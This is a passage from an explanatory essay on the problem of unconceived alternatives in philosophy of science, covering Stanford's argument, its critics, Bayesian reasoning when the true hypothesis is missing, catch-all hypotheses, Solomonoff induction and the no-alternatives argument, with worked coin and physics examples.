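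A physicist in 1830 could have applied Chakravartty's rule without knowing any of this. An experimenter could tilt the glass, change the material or polarise the light to control how much light the surface reflected, but nobody could manipulate the ether in a comparable way. Following the rule, the physicist would have believed the formula and been cautious about the ether. That would have been the right approach, but few physicists took it. Maxwell wrote in the 1870s that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets.

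But the formula only relates the brightness of beams of light, and an instrumentalist would rely on it too. Chakravartty's rule is less helpful about what light is. Experimenters in 1830 could also make beams interfere and control the resulting bands of light and dark, which looks like excellent causal knowledge of a continuous wave. In quantum theory, light delivers its energy in separate packets called photons. A photon that reaches the glass either bounces back, with a 4% chance, or doesn't. The calculation of that chance still involves something wavelike, but nobody in 1830 could have said which part of the idea of a wave to keep. The example therefore supports Chakravartty about the equations and Stanford about the nature of light.

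### Doubting some theories and not others

Magnus thinks the new induction would still be a problem for realists who have other answers to Laudan. For example, the philosopher Peter Lipton compared science to natural selection. If scientists keep weeding out bad theories, we should expect many rejected theories and a good set of surviving ones. But scientists can select only from theories that somebody has proposed, just as natural selection works only on variants that have arisen. Magnus adds that research depends on shared assumptions, and that waiting to survey every alternative would be counterproductive. If he is right, scientists will miss some alternatives even when they do their work well.

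He nevertheless holds that only the restricted version of Stanford's argument succeeds. He calls this version a retail argument, as opposed to a wholesale one against nearly all of science, so each theory has to be examined separately.

Stanford accepts that microbes and prehistoric animals exist, but he questions whether gravity bends the light of distant stars and whether spiders and humans share an ancestor. Magnus disagrees about the starlight, since astronomers have observed the effect near the Sun during eclipses and the Sun is a typical star. He finds the common ancestor trickier, but points out that it is just another prehistoric animal. He thinks even realists should be cautious about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and about dark energy, which cosmologists use to explain the universe's accelerating expansion.

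But it can be hard to tell whether an inference is eliminative. Eclipse photographs show that starlight bends near the Sun, but to conclude that gravity bends it, astronomers had to rule out other causes, such as refraction in the gas around the Sun. So even Magnus's example of a safe claim involves some elimination, though astronomers could check the list of possible causes fairly well.

Magnus also doubts that historians could quantify the problem by finding, say, that elimination failed in 90% of past cases and applying that figure to present theories. Scientists rely on elimination for different reasons in different fields, so the past cases do not form a single population.

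### The cathedral problem

To apply the argument to particular theories, we need to know which ones are vulnerable to it. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's own evidence makes this difficult. The scientists in Stanford's cases thought they had considered everything plausible, so we cannot treat a theory as safe just because the possibilities in its field seem fully listed rather than vague and open-ended.

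A list of theories can also be complete but too coarse to use. Anthropologists used to argue over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and then spread, or evolved in several regions. Those two options, together with the remaining ones, such as that humans evolved only outside Africa, covered every possibility. But as geneticists collected more data, the debate shifted to comparing many theories that differed in how much modern and archaic populations interbred.

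It is unclear what Darwin's failure implies about modern genetics, which differs greatly from the theories of his day, so a field's own history may be a weak guide to its current theories. Ruhmkorff thinks it is more promising to look for features of research associated with past mistakes. John Ioannidis did this in medicine, linking refuted findings to small samples and selective publication. Doing the same for all of fundamental science would be an enormous project.

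Karl Popper compared scientists to the masons who build a cathedral. Masons who lay the foundations know that they will not live to see the building finished, and scientists may have to wait just as long for evidence about unconceived alternatives. If a theory stays stable through generations of hard, well-funded efforts to replace it, and it fits with theories in other fields, later scientists may have good reason to think that no serious rivals remain. Scientists now have to decide what to believe without that evidence.

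Stanford thinks scientists should be instrumentalists. Ruhmkorff tentatively prefers to let them choose how optimistic to be, because he worries that a general duty to be instrumentalist would disrupt the work that might settle the matter. Some scientists would find it harder to think with a theory if they had to treat it as a useful fiction. Some would be less willing to spend a career on a theory they expected to prove false. And people who keep succeeding with a theory tend to start believing it, so they would have to make an effort not to.

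These are guesses about psychology, and Ruhmkorff calls for studies to test them. He admits that instrumentalists might search harder for alternatives, which would help to produce the evidence that future scientists need. His argument is a good reason not to impose one attitude on every scientist, but even if belief makes people work harder, it doesn't make their theory more likely to be true.

### What counts as a relevant alternative

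Stanford's argument concerns only relevant alternatives, since nobody needs to rule out absurd ones. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) considers three ways of defining them. If an alternative is relevant only when it has a real chance of being true, Stanford's list of missed alternatives shrinks. Darwin missed both Weismann's theory and modern genetics, but the germ-plasm does not break up as Weismann thought, so only modern genetics counts. Each line of theories then contains a single missed alternative, the one we accept now, and we need little historical research to know that earlier scientists lacked it. The result is the same if today's scientists decide which alternatives were plausible.

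We could instead ask what scientists of the time would have found plausible. This definition suits Stanford's argument, but it makes his claim harder to establish, because someone has to show how scientists would have judged a theory they never saw. Those scientists lacked the later evidence and many of the supporting assumptions. If we imagine giving them both, the test becomes too easy, for the reason Magnus gave with the computer simulation.

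Galton published his theory within a decade of pangenesis, and Wallace judged it an improvement, so we don't have to guess whether it was a serious option at the time. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, tentatively accepts that a common-cause theory was a serious option in Darwin's day, but objects that Stanford never explains what kept Darwin from thinking of it. If the obstacle was peculiar to Darwin, we can conclude little about scientists today. Stanford replies that whatever limits past scientists had, we presumably have limits of our own. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how serious ours are.

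Park (2019), in *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives*, agrees with Ruhmkorff that a list of past failures cannot settle whether the theories accepted now will fail too. In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis tried to explain why about 10% of the women in one maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever, compared with 2% in another. He rejected five explanations before deciding that medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. Someone who had watched the first five fail could have predicted that the sixth would fail too, or that it was more likely to succeed because fewer wrong explanations remained. Park thinks neither realists nor their critics have shown that their reading of the history of science is more probable.

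Park also sees no reason why scientists should be able to find successful theories but not true ones. His own example suggests a reason. Deaths fell after Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, but Semmelweis blamed decaying animal matter, and doctors later found that bacteria cause the disease. The death rate showed him clearly that the washing worked, but he had no comparable sign that he was right about the cause.

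### Missing observations, models and instruments

Scientists can also fail to think of things other than theories, such as an idea they need to interpret evidence they already have. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom imagines archaeologists who have never heard of rabbits, which died out long ago. They find murals by a vanished people and record them as pictures of ducks. When somebody digs up the remains of a rabbit, a younger colleague suggests that the murals show rabbits.

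Scientists can also lack the models they usually need to get predictions from a theory. To apply Newton's mechanics to a pendulum, physicists began by ignoring friction and the mass of the rod. A correct theory can seem to fit real pendulums badly until somebody builds a better model. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that Newton's law of gravity accounted for only half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, and he proposed changing the law. Two years later he extended the calculation and found that the original law accounted for nearly all of it.

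Rowbottom extends the argument to instruments, experiments and methods. Scientists cannot choose between two theories using an experiment that nobody has devised or an instrument that nobody has invented. This makes the problem worse, because it affects comparisons between theories that scientists already have. Clairaut, for example, misjudged Newton's theory even though he knew it well.

Rowbottom asks realists why they expect their judgements to survive once scientists think of what they are now missing. Unlike Stanford, he does not infer present failures from past ones, so he avoids disputes about how past cases are sampled. But his challenge is also weaker, because examples of what scientists can overlook do not show how often such oversights have led them to wrong conclusions.

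### Dark matter and the value of looking

Stanford thinks that the dispute should affect scientists' choice of research. Dellsén examines this claim in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, using dark matter as an example. In the standard model of cosmology, dark matter is invisible and makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy. The model assumes that general relativity is right on large scales. It has correctly predicted, among other things, how galaxies rotate and are distributed.

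A few physicists are working on a rival to dark matter called Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, which changes the laws of motion and gravity instead of adding unseen matter. Dellsén says it is unclear how much of the evidence MOND can explain, or whether it can do without dark matter completely. Astronomers had faced the same choice between unseen matter and a new law when the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match predictions.

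Someone who is convinced that dark matter exists will expect a search for theories without it to fail. Stanford infers that realists have less reason than anti-realists to encourage such searches. Dellsén replies that the value of a search also depends on what each outcome is worth:

value of searching = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance of finding a better theory, S is the value of finding one, and F is the value of searching and failing. Realists assign a lower p than anti-realists do, but Dellsén argues that they should assign a higher S and F. Their S should be higher because they expect a theory that beats the old one to be approximately true, while anti-realists expect it to be false too. Their F should be higher because they take a failed search as stronger evidence for the accepted theory.

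Suppose a realist puts p at 5%, S at 100 and F at 5, while an anti-realist puts p at 20%, S at 40 and F at 1. The search is then worth 9.75 to the realist and 8.8 to the anti-realist. If the anti-realist raises p to 30%, the search is worth 12.7 to them, more than it is worth to the realist. These invented numbers illustrate Dellsén's point that Stanford's conclusion does not follow from p alone.

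His argument works best against someone who doubts fundamental theories in general. An astrophysicist might doubt dark matter in particular and expect a successful theory without it to be roughly true. They would value finding such a theory as highly as a realist does and think it more likely to be found, so the search would usually be worth more to them than to the realist.

### How exposed a theory is

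In his more recent work, Stanford finds that many realists and instrumentalists have moved closer together, onto what he calls a "Middle Path". Both groups expect future changes in science to be as deep as past ones, and think scientists can compare rival theories fairly. They also accept that successful theories succeed for a reason. General relativity, for example, explains why Newton's theory is so accurate under most conditions. They still disagree about whether we can tell, before a theory is replaced, which parts of it explain its success. Stanford thinks we generally can't.

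This position leaves more room for judging theories case by case than older forms of realism and instrumentalism did. Chakravartty had noticed in 2007 that he and Stanford were both moving in that direction. But Stanford also rejects extreme particularism, which would leave no useful guidance beyond individual cases.

The arguments about selective realism and elimination suggest that a theory is more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives if scientists accept it mainly because its known rivals failed, and less vulnerable if they can isolate and manipulate what it describes. Geneticists can now delete a gene or switch it off and observe the effect, but nobody could do this with the gemmules Darwin proposed to explain heredity.

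Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, argues that connections between theories also reduce the number of serious rivals, including those that nobody has conceived. If scientists expect two theories to fit together, they can use the evidence for one to exclude rivals to the other. A new theory of how the Sun shines would have to fit what physicists know about nuclear reactions, a restriction that did not exist in 1862. But these connections make a theory more secure only if the theories it is connected to are sound. Kelvin's estimates of the ages of the Earth and the Sun agreed closely, but both were far too low.

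A long and open-minded search that finds no rivals is reassuring too. By these standards, the claim that genes are made of DNA is fairly safe. The hypothesis of dark energy is much less secure, because cosmologists infer it from the expansion of the universe and nobody can manipulate it.

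## Bayesian inference when the true hypothesis is missing

Scientists who accept a theory because its known rivals failed tend to feel more secure the worse those rivals did. This confidence can be misleading, because a reasoner who correctly applies Bayes' rule to plenty of good evidence can become almost certain of a false hypothesis if the true one is not among those considered. Statisticians call the absence of the true hypothesis misspecification, and a coin example shows how it works.

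### Seventy heads

Someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. A statistician is considering only two hypotheses about the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads on each toss. One is that the bias is 0.4 and the other that it is 0.6, and she gave them equal priors. Each head is 1.5 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.4, and each tail is 1.5 times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.6. There are 40 more heads than tails, so the evidence favours 0.6 by a factor of

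1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

She is now more than 99.99999% sure that the bias is 0.6. Then a colleague suggests that it might be 0.7, and she starts again with equal priors for all three hypotheses. Seventy heads are 8.7 times as probable with a bias of 0.7 as with a bias of 0.6. Her posterior probability that the bias is 0.7 is therefore about 0.90, and her probability that it is 0.6 falls to about 0.10.

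The evidence still favours 0.6 over 0.4 by 11 million to one. Like the mechanic with the cable, the statistician compared the hypotheses on her list correctly but trusted the best of them too much.

### What the posterior settles on

More tosses would not have helped her while she had only two hypotheses. To see why, we need a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a coin whose true bias is p and a hypothesis that puts it at q, the divergence is

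p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is the average, per toss, of the logarithm of how much more probable the truth made the result than the hypothesis did. For data with more than two possible results, the same kind of term is added up over all of them.

If the true bias is 0.7, the divergence is 0.022 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.184 for 0.4. The difference is 0.162, so each toss multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by about 1.18 on average. At that rate, 100 tosses multiply the odds by 11 million, and 200 tosses by more than 100 trillion.

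Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on the hypotheses in the class with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with the first general study of this behaviour. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), extended the result to much richer classes, whose hypotheses cannot be specified by a finite list of numbers. The result usually assumes that the prior gives some weight to hypotheses near the one closest to the truth, but Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013), give examples in which this assumption is not enough.

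The posterior may never converge if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Berk (1966) gave an example in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a simple case in which a fair coin is tossed and the only two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. They are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, a fair coin has a 37% chance of giving at least 55 heads or at least 55 tails, and either result would make a statistician favour one hypothesis by more than a million to one. With more tosses, she could become just as sure of the other.

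"Closest" here refers only to predictions of the kind of data the statistician collects. The rule picks out the best available predictor, which might reassure an instrumentalist, but that predictor can still be poor. Someone who is nearly certain that the bias is 0.6 should be happy to sell, for 65p, a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads. If the bias is really 0.7, the seller loses 5p per ticket on average and becomes more confident of 0.6 over 0.4 as the tosses continue.

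### Checking the favoured hypothesis

The seller could notice that something was wrong without having a better hypothesis in mind. In a predictive check, a statistician asks how probable a result at least as extreme as the actual one would be if the favoured hypothesis were true. With a bias of 0.6, the chance of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.025, or one in forty. That is low enough to justify looking for another explanation, though the result could still be chance. For 700 or more heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability is below one in a billion.

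A true hypothesis can make the data very improbable, so improbable data alone are not a reason to reject a hypothesis. Even if a coin has a 0.7 probability of landing heads, any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails has a probability below one in a trillion trillion. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, say that people typically introduce a new theory when the evidence was very improbable on every hypothesis they were considering and other evidence would have been more probable. Le Verrier faced such evidence in Mercury's orbit more than fifty years before anyone had a theory that explained it.

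Predictive checks miss many errors, however. Fourteen heads in 20 tosses is the same proportion as 70 in 100, but a coin with a bias of 0.6 has a 25% chance of giving at least 14 heads, so the smaller experiment would raise no suspicion. The statistician might also check the wrong feature of the data. Suppose a conjuror repeatedly produces three heads and then two tails. The total after 100 tosses is 60 heads, exactly what 0.6 predicts. She would have to look at the order of the results to notice that there are never more than three heads in a row, whereas a coin with that bias would almost certainly have produced a longer run.

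A check cannot detect a missing hypothesis that predicts the same results as the favoured one, as the faulty-immobiliser hypothesis did in the mechanic's tests. Stanford's argument concerns rivals of this kind. So when a theory passes its checks, we have good reason to rely on it for similar predictions, but only a weak answer to Stanford.

### None of the above

The statistician could have reserved some probability for hypotheses she had not thought of. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, suggested in 1970 that open-minded reasoners should include a catch-all hypothesis, which here means that neither 0.4 nor 0.6 is right. The philosopher John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. When someone proposes 0.7, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 stay the same.

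Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 0.10 and the other two 0.45 each. To update on the 70 heads, she also needs a likelihood for the catch-all, the probability of 70 heads if neither hypothesis is right. That depends on what is right instead:

| What the catch-all turns out to contain | Probability of 70 heads | Posterior of the catch-all | Posterior of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias of 0.7 | 0.087 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
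| Any bias from 0 to 1, all equally probable | 0.0099 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| A bias of 0.9 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000004 | more than 0.999 |

The prior is the same in every row, but the posterior of the catch-all ranges from almost zero to two-thirds. Even the catch-all in the middle row is too narrow because, as Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, it must also include coins that have no fixed bias or whose tosses affect one another. It also includes the hypothesis that a conjuror arranged exactly this sequence, which makes the data certain. If she used that hypothesis to set the catch-all's likelihood, any sequence of tosses would support the catch-all.

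The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's likelihood. Kelvin couldn't use his proviso about unknown sources of heat in a calculation because it had neither a prior nor a likelihood. One proposed safeguard for AI reserves probability for missing explanations, but holding the catch-all at 10% whatever the evidence amounts to choosing a likelihood. In this example, the statistician would be assuming that 70 heads are half as probable under the catch-all as under 0.6, which she has no reason to believe.

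### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving both numbers blank. In what they call the vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism, the reasoner writes τ for the prior of the catch-all and x for the probability it gives the evidence, and assigns neither a value. If L₀.₆ and L₀.₄ are the likelihoods of the two explicit hypotheses, the posterior of 0.6 is

(1 − τ) × ½ × L₀.₆ ÷ [(1 − τ) × ½ × (L₀.₆ + L₀.₄) + τ × x]

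We can't calculate this without τ and x. But the posterior for a bias of 0.4 has the same denominator, so the unknowns cancel when we divide one posterior by the other, and a bias of 0.6 is still 11 million times as probable as 0.4. In the silent version, the reasoner leaves out the catch-all and reads every probability as conditional on the truth being on the list. The statistician would then say that if the bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, it is almost certainly 0.6.

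Their own example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if it is careless. The evidence favours carelessness by more than three million to one, but five positives are so improbable either way that she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated. If they were, five positives would be certain. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

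The inspector has used old evidence to support a new hypothesis, which standard Bayesian theory has trouble representing. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that once a reasoner has updated on some evidence, the probability of that evidence is one, and updating on it again changes nothing. Yet Einstein's theory seemed to gain support from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Wenmackers and Romeijn let the inspector go back, give the new hypothesis the prior it would have had at the start, and redo the calculation, keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities as they were. They recommend working silently most of the time and switching to the vocal version when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

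Setting a prior after seeing the data is risky, though, because the data may have suggested the hypothesis. The statistician's colleague probably proposed 0.7 because there were 70 heads, and would have proposed 0.73 if there had been 73, so giving 0.7 the same prior as 0.6 is generous. If the new hypothesis is only that the coin has some other bias, with every value equally probable, 70 heads are no more probable under it than under 0.6 (second row of the table). Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using objective information, such as how often test strips are contaminated, to set the prior. This should work for test strips, but no comparable record exists for new theories of gravity.

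Leaving τ blank answers one of Earman's worries. If each new theory takes its probability from a fixed reserve, later theories have to start with less and less. A blank τ removes the fixed reserve, but the reasoner then never learns how probable any hypothesis is overall. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and call the result a theory of conditional belief. It suits a scientist who wants to compare hypotheses, but it isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether to close the restaurant.

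### Coming to consider a new hypothesis

Philosophers call the inspector's change of mind awareness growth, because she began to consider a possibility she had not formulated before. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of choosing among three restaurants and forgetting a fourth round the corner. If the reasoner has already divided all the probability among the known options, a new option can only start at zero, and Bayes' rule would keep it there whatever the evidence.

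Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule of preserving the ratios between old hypotheses is a version of Reverse Bayesianism. It is reasonable in the inspector's case, since learning that strips can be contaminated tells her nothing about whether careful or careless kitchens are more common. But Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that the rule has exceptions, and Romanovskiy adds two more. The coin case could also produce an exception. Suppose the statistician learns that the workshop that made the coin also makes coins with a bias of 0.7. She might suspect that its machines tend to make coins that favour heads, and so raise her probability for a bias of 0.6 relative to 0.4. A defender of the rule could answer that she has learned a fact about the workshop as well as a new hypothesis, but in practice people often learn both at once. Romanovskiy concludes that the rule can be part of a general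 procedure even though it sometimes fails.

Writers on the subject also disagree about whether Bayesians need to change their theory at all. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* describes someone who is given a wrapped book, thinks it might be a novel or poetry, and has never heard of short stories. Most writers think that an orthodox Bayesian could handle this only by giving a probability to "something else", which they consider impossible to do sensibly. De Canson disagrees, because a recipient who knows that the giver loves experimental literature has a good reason to think that the book is probably something else, without knowing what. Similarly, a physicist impressed by how many past theories have failed could be confident that nobody has proposed the right one yet.

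De Canson adds that explicit hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. The recipient may know what novels and poems are but have no idea which the giver would choose. Anyone who assigns a probability to rain must also assign one to no rain, which covers many kinds of weather. So orthodox Bayesians always have a catch-all when their list is incomplete, and can treat awareness growth as dividing the catch-all more finely. A recipient who learns about short stories, for example, splits "something else" into short stories and the rest.

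This shows that a catch-all can sometimes have a reasonable probability. The examples work because the reasoner knows something general that bears on the unnamed possibilities, such as the giver's taste. In science that knowledge would have to come from the historical record, and Ruhmkorff objected that the record does not show how often present theories have serious rivals that nobody has conceived. The physicist's pessimism also supplies only a prior. It gives no basis for estimating how probable the next measurement would be if nobody has formulated the right theory.

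Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all a definite prior or likelihood, but finds that the arguments for always including one fail. It is reasonable to leave the catch-all out when there are good grounds for thinking the list of hypotheses is complete, as with the five suspects in the secluded manor.

### Every computable hypothesis

Another approach is to put every hypothesis on the list from the start. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that comes close to this. It includes every computer program that could have produced the data, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with an advantage. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations and Ockham's preference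 for the simplest one.

A program that simulates a coin with a bias of 0.7 is short, so the statistician would have had that hypothesis before the first toss. The list also includes the conjuror's repeating pattern. The lengths of the programs fix the prior weights in advance, so the statistician can't give a hypothesis a high prior after seeing the data.

Solomonoff's method also comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the true process is on the list with a weight of w. The method's overall probability for any data is a sum over the whole list, so it can't be less than w times the probability that the true process gives those data. It follows that, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, the method's predictions can fall behind those of someone who knows the truth by at most

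ln(1 ÷ w)

in total, however long the data continue. The statistician with only 0.4 and 0.6 has no such limit, because she falls behind by another 0.022 per toss on average for ever.

Solomonoff's ideal reasoner would hardly ever lack the right hypothesis, but no person or computer can carry out its calculation. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs eventually produce the data, and some run for a very long time before producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will ever stop. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore treat the method as a gold standard to approximate. But every approximation that a real computer can run must leave out some programs or stop running them too early, so the true hypothesis may be missing again.

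The method is also designed for prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter say that for purely practical purposes, only the predictions matter, not the models behind them. This would satisfy an instrumentalist, but a realist wants to know what light is made of as well as how much of it a sheet of glass reflects.

### When nobody finds an alternative

Scientists who cannot list every possible theory may still learn something from failing to find alternatives to the one they have. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask when such a failure is evidence for the existing theory. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, part of the accepted theory of how particles get their mass. From the 1980s, physicists were confident in it partly because they could find no other way to account for the data. In 2012, experimenters found the particle it predicts.

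The argument uses four variables:

- T: whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: whether scientists have failed to find an alternative.
- Y: how many suitable alternatives there are, including any that nobody has conceived.
- D: how difficult the problem is for these scientists, given their abilities, mathematics and equipment.

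Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions about them:

1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes failure more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more probable that the theory is adequate.
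5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes failure more probable at some level of difficulty and also makes the theory more likely to be adequate.

They then prove that failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate:

P(T given F) > P(T)

The failure to find alternatives makes it more probable that few exist, and if there are few, scientists are more likely to have found an adequate theory already. The proof holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner is not certain that there are.

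The theorem shows that the probability goes up, but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues point out that the search may have failed because the problem is too hard for current science. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is either one alternative or ten, the problem is either easy or hard, and each possibility starts at 50%. The chance that scientists find no alternative is:

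| | One alternative | Ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Hard problem | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Suppose also that the accepted theory is as likely as any of the others to be the adequate one, so its chance is one in two if there is one alternative and one in eleven if there are ten. Before the search, the theory's probability is 30%. After scientists search and find nothing, it rises to 34%, while the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77%. The failed search is much stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is adequate. If the scientists had known that the problem was easy, the same failure would have raised the theory's probability to 46%.

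So the argument is strong only if there is separate evidence that the searchers would have found an alternative if one existed. Kelvin and his contemporaries could think of no adequate source for the Sun's heat except gravity, but the problem was very hard without nuclear physics. Dawid and colleagues propose looking at a research programme's record. If its theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, that suggests that there were few alternatives to them, and perhaps that there are few now. Stanford uses the history of science in much the same way and reaches the opposite conclusion, so the result depends heavily on which theories count as similar.

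Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, calls unconceived alternatives the "obvious vulnerability" of the argument and says the argument needs support from other evidence. Wolf also reports Carlo Rovelli's remark that supporters of string theory and of loop quantum gravity, two competing approaches to gravity, each regard their own as the only game in town. Each group is right given its own assumptions. Tushar Menon objects that the argument gives significant support only to someone with implausibly fine-tuned priors. Dawid replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful field. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, stresses that such support is never conclusive.

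Even a strong version of the argument would not establish scientific realism. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, Dawid and colleagues count them as one. This keeps the number of alternatives manageable, but it means their conclusion is about what the theory predicts, not whether its account of unobservable things is true.

### Unknown explanations in particle physics

Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, found a way to assign unconceived explanations both a prior and a likelihood. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner of a different kind. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to produce some of these partners, but they did not appear. Dawid and Wells asked how confident in supersymmetry a reasonable physicist should have been before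 and after this result.

They define each unknown explanation by the evidence that it would explain. When physicists extrapolate the strengths of three fundamental forces to very high energies, the strengths almost meet. Theories that combine supersymmetry with a grand unified theory, in which the three forces are aspects of one, lead us to expect this. Without either, Dawid and Wells put the chance of such a near-meeting at one in 1,000. They then add the hypothesis that some other explanation exists that nobody has thought of. By definition it would explain the near-meeting, so its likelihood for that evidence is one. If its prior is u, the probability of the near-meeting without supersymmetry or grand unification is

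0.001 × (1 − u) + u

With u at 2.5%, this is about 0.026, and nearly all of it comes from the unknown explanation. Replacing one in 1,000 with one in a trillion would hardly change the result. Dawid and Wells conclude that the size of an extreme coincidence matters little, because the chance of an unconceived explanation limits how much the coincidence can support any known theory.

They combine four basic theories with five possible additions, which makes 128 hypotheses. One of the additions is a different way of judging how surprising one coincidence is, and another covers known explanations as well as unknown ones. The results for three imaginary physicists are:

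| Physicist | Prior for each purely unconceived explanation | Supersymmetry before the collider results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 22% | 19% |

The optimist and the neutral physicist both start with a 10% prior for supersymmetry, so the gap between them reflects their views about missing explanations and how they judge that one coincidence. The pessimist is lower partly because of starting at 5%. Dawid and Wells base the 2.5% on their sense of how often a promising but untested theory turns out well, about one in forty. They say they are not recommending particular values.

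Dawid and Wells's solution to the missing likelihood treats the unknown explanations as independent of each other. The known particles also fit the patterns that grand unified theories require, and Dawid and Wells count this as separate evidence with its own unknown explanation. To explain both facts without grand unification, the neutral physicist needs two unlikely explanations, with a joint prior of 2.5% × 2.5%, or about one in 1,600. But a single unconceived theory might explain both, as grand unification does. If that theory had a prior of 2.5%, the two facts together would be more than fifteen times as probable without grand unification as they are in the model. The high figures for supersymmetry may therefore be too high, because they depend on strong support for grand unification.

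### Unknown theories of consciousness

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, faced a similar problem and decided not to reserve any probability for views missing from their model. They estimate how strongly the evidence suggests that various systems are conscious, including chickens and the large language models of 2024. They use 13 views about consciousness, from scientific theories to the informal idea that things that seem like people are conscious. The model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a representation of itself. Experts judged which indicators each system has, but Shiller and colleagues settled obvious cases themselves, such as whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules. The model calculates the probability that a system is conscious according to each view, then averages the results, giving more weight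 to views that experts find more plausible. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models, but not decisively.

The average assumes that the 13 views cover all the possibilities, which Shiller and colleagues acknowledge is false. The list leaves out some existing theories, such as panpsychism, on which consciousness is a basic feature of matter. The right theory may also be one that nobody has developed. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but did not know what prior to give it or what it would predict about each system. They also think the broader views on their list could stand in for many unknown theories. For example, someone who expects the right theory to involve an undiscovered property of brains could use general similarity to living things as a guide.

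Dawid and Wells could define an unknown explanation by a fact it had to explain, such as the near-meeting of the three forces' strengths. The nearest equivalent for consciousness is that any acceptable theory must count people as conscious, but that leaves open what the theory would imply about a language model. Shiller and colleagues therefore had good reasons to leave out the unknown theory, but their averages are then conditional on the true theory being on their list, like the probabilities of a silent open-minded Bayesian.

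They could still have shown how much an unknown theory might matter. Suppose that the listed views give an average probability of p, and that missing theories deserve a share w of the total weight. Since a missing theory could give any probability from zero to one, the overall figure must lie between

(1 − w) × p and (1 − w) × p + w

If p were 10% and w were 20%, the range would be 8% to 28%. This calculation needs a value for w, which Shiller and colleagues say they do not have, but it needs no assumption about what the missing theories predict.

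## Experiments on how people judge an incomplete list

Anyone who wants to reserve probability for missing explanations has to estimate how much their list leaves out. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by removing items from a list and seeing whether people allow for them. The experimenters know what is missing, whereas historians can seldom be sure what Darwin or Kelvin failed to consider.

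### Why a car fails to start

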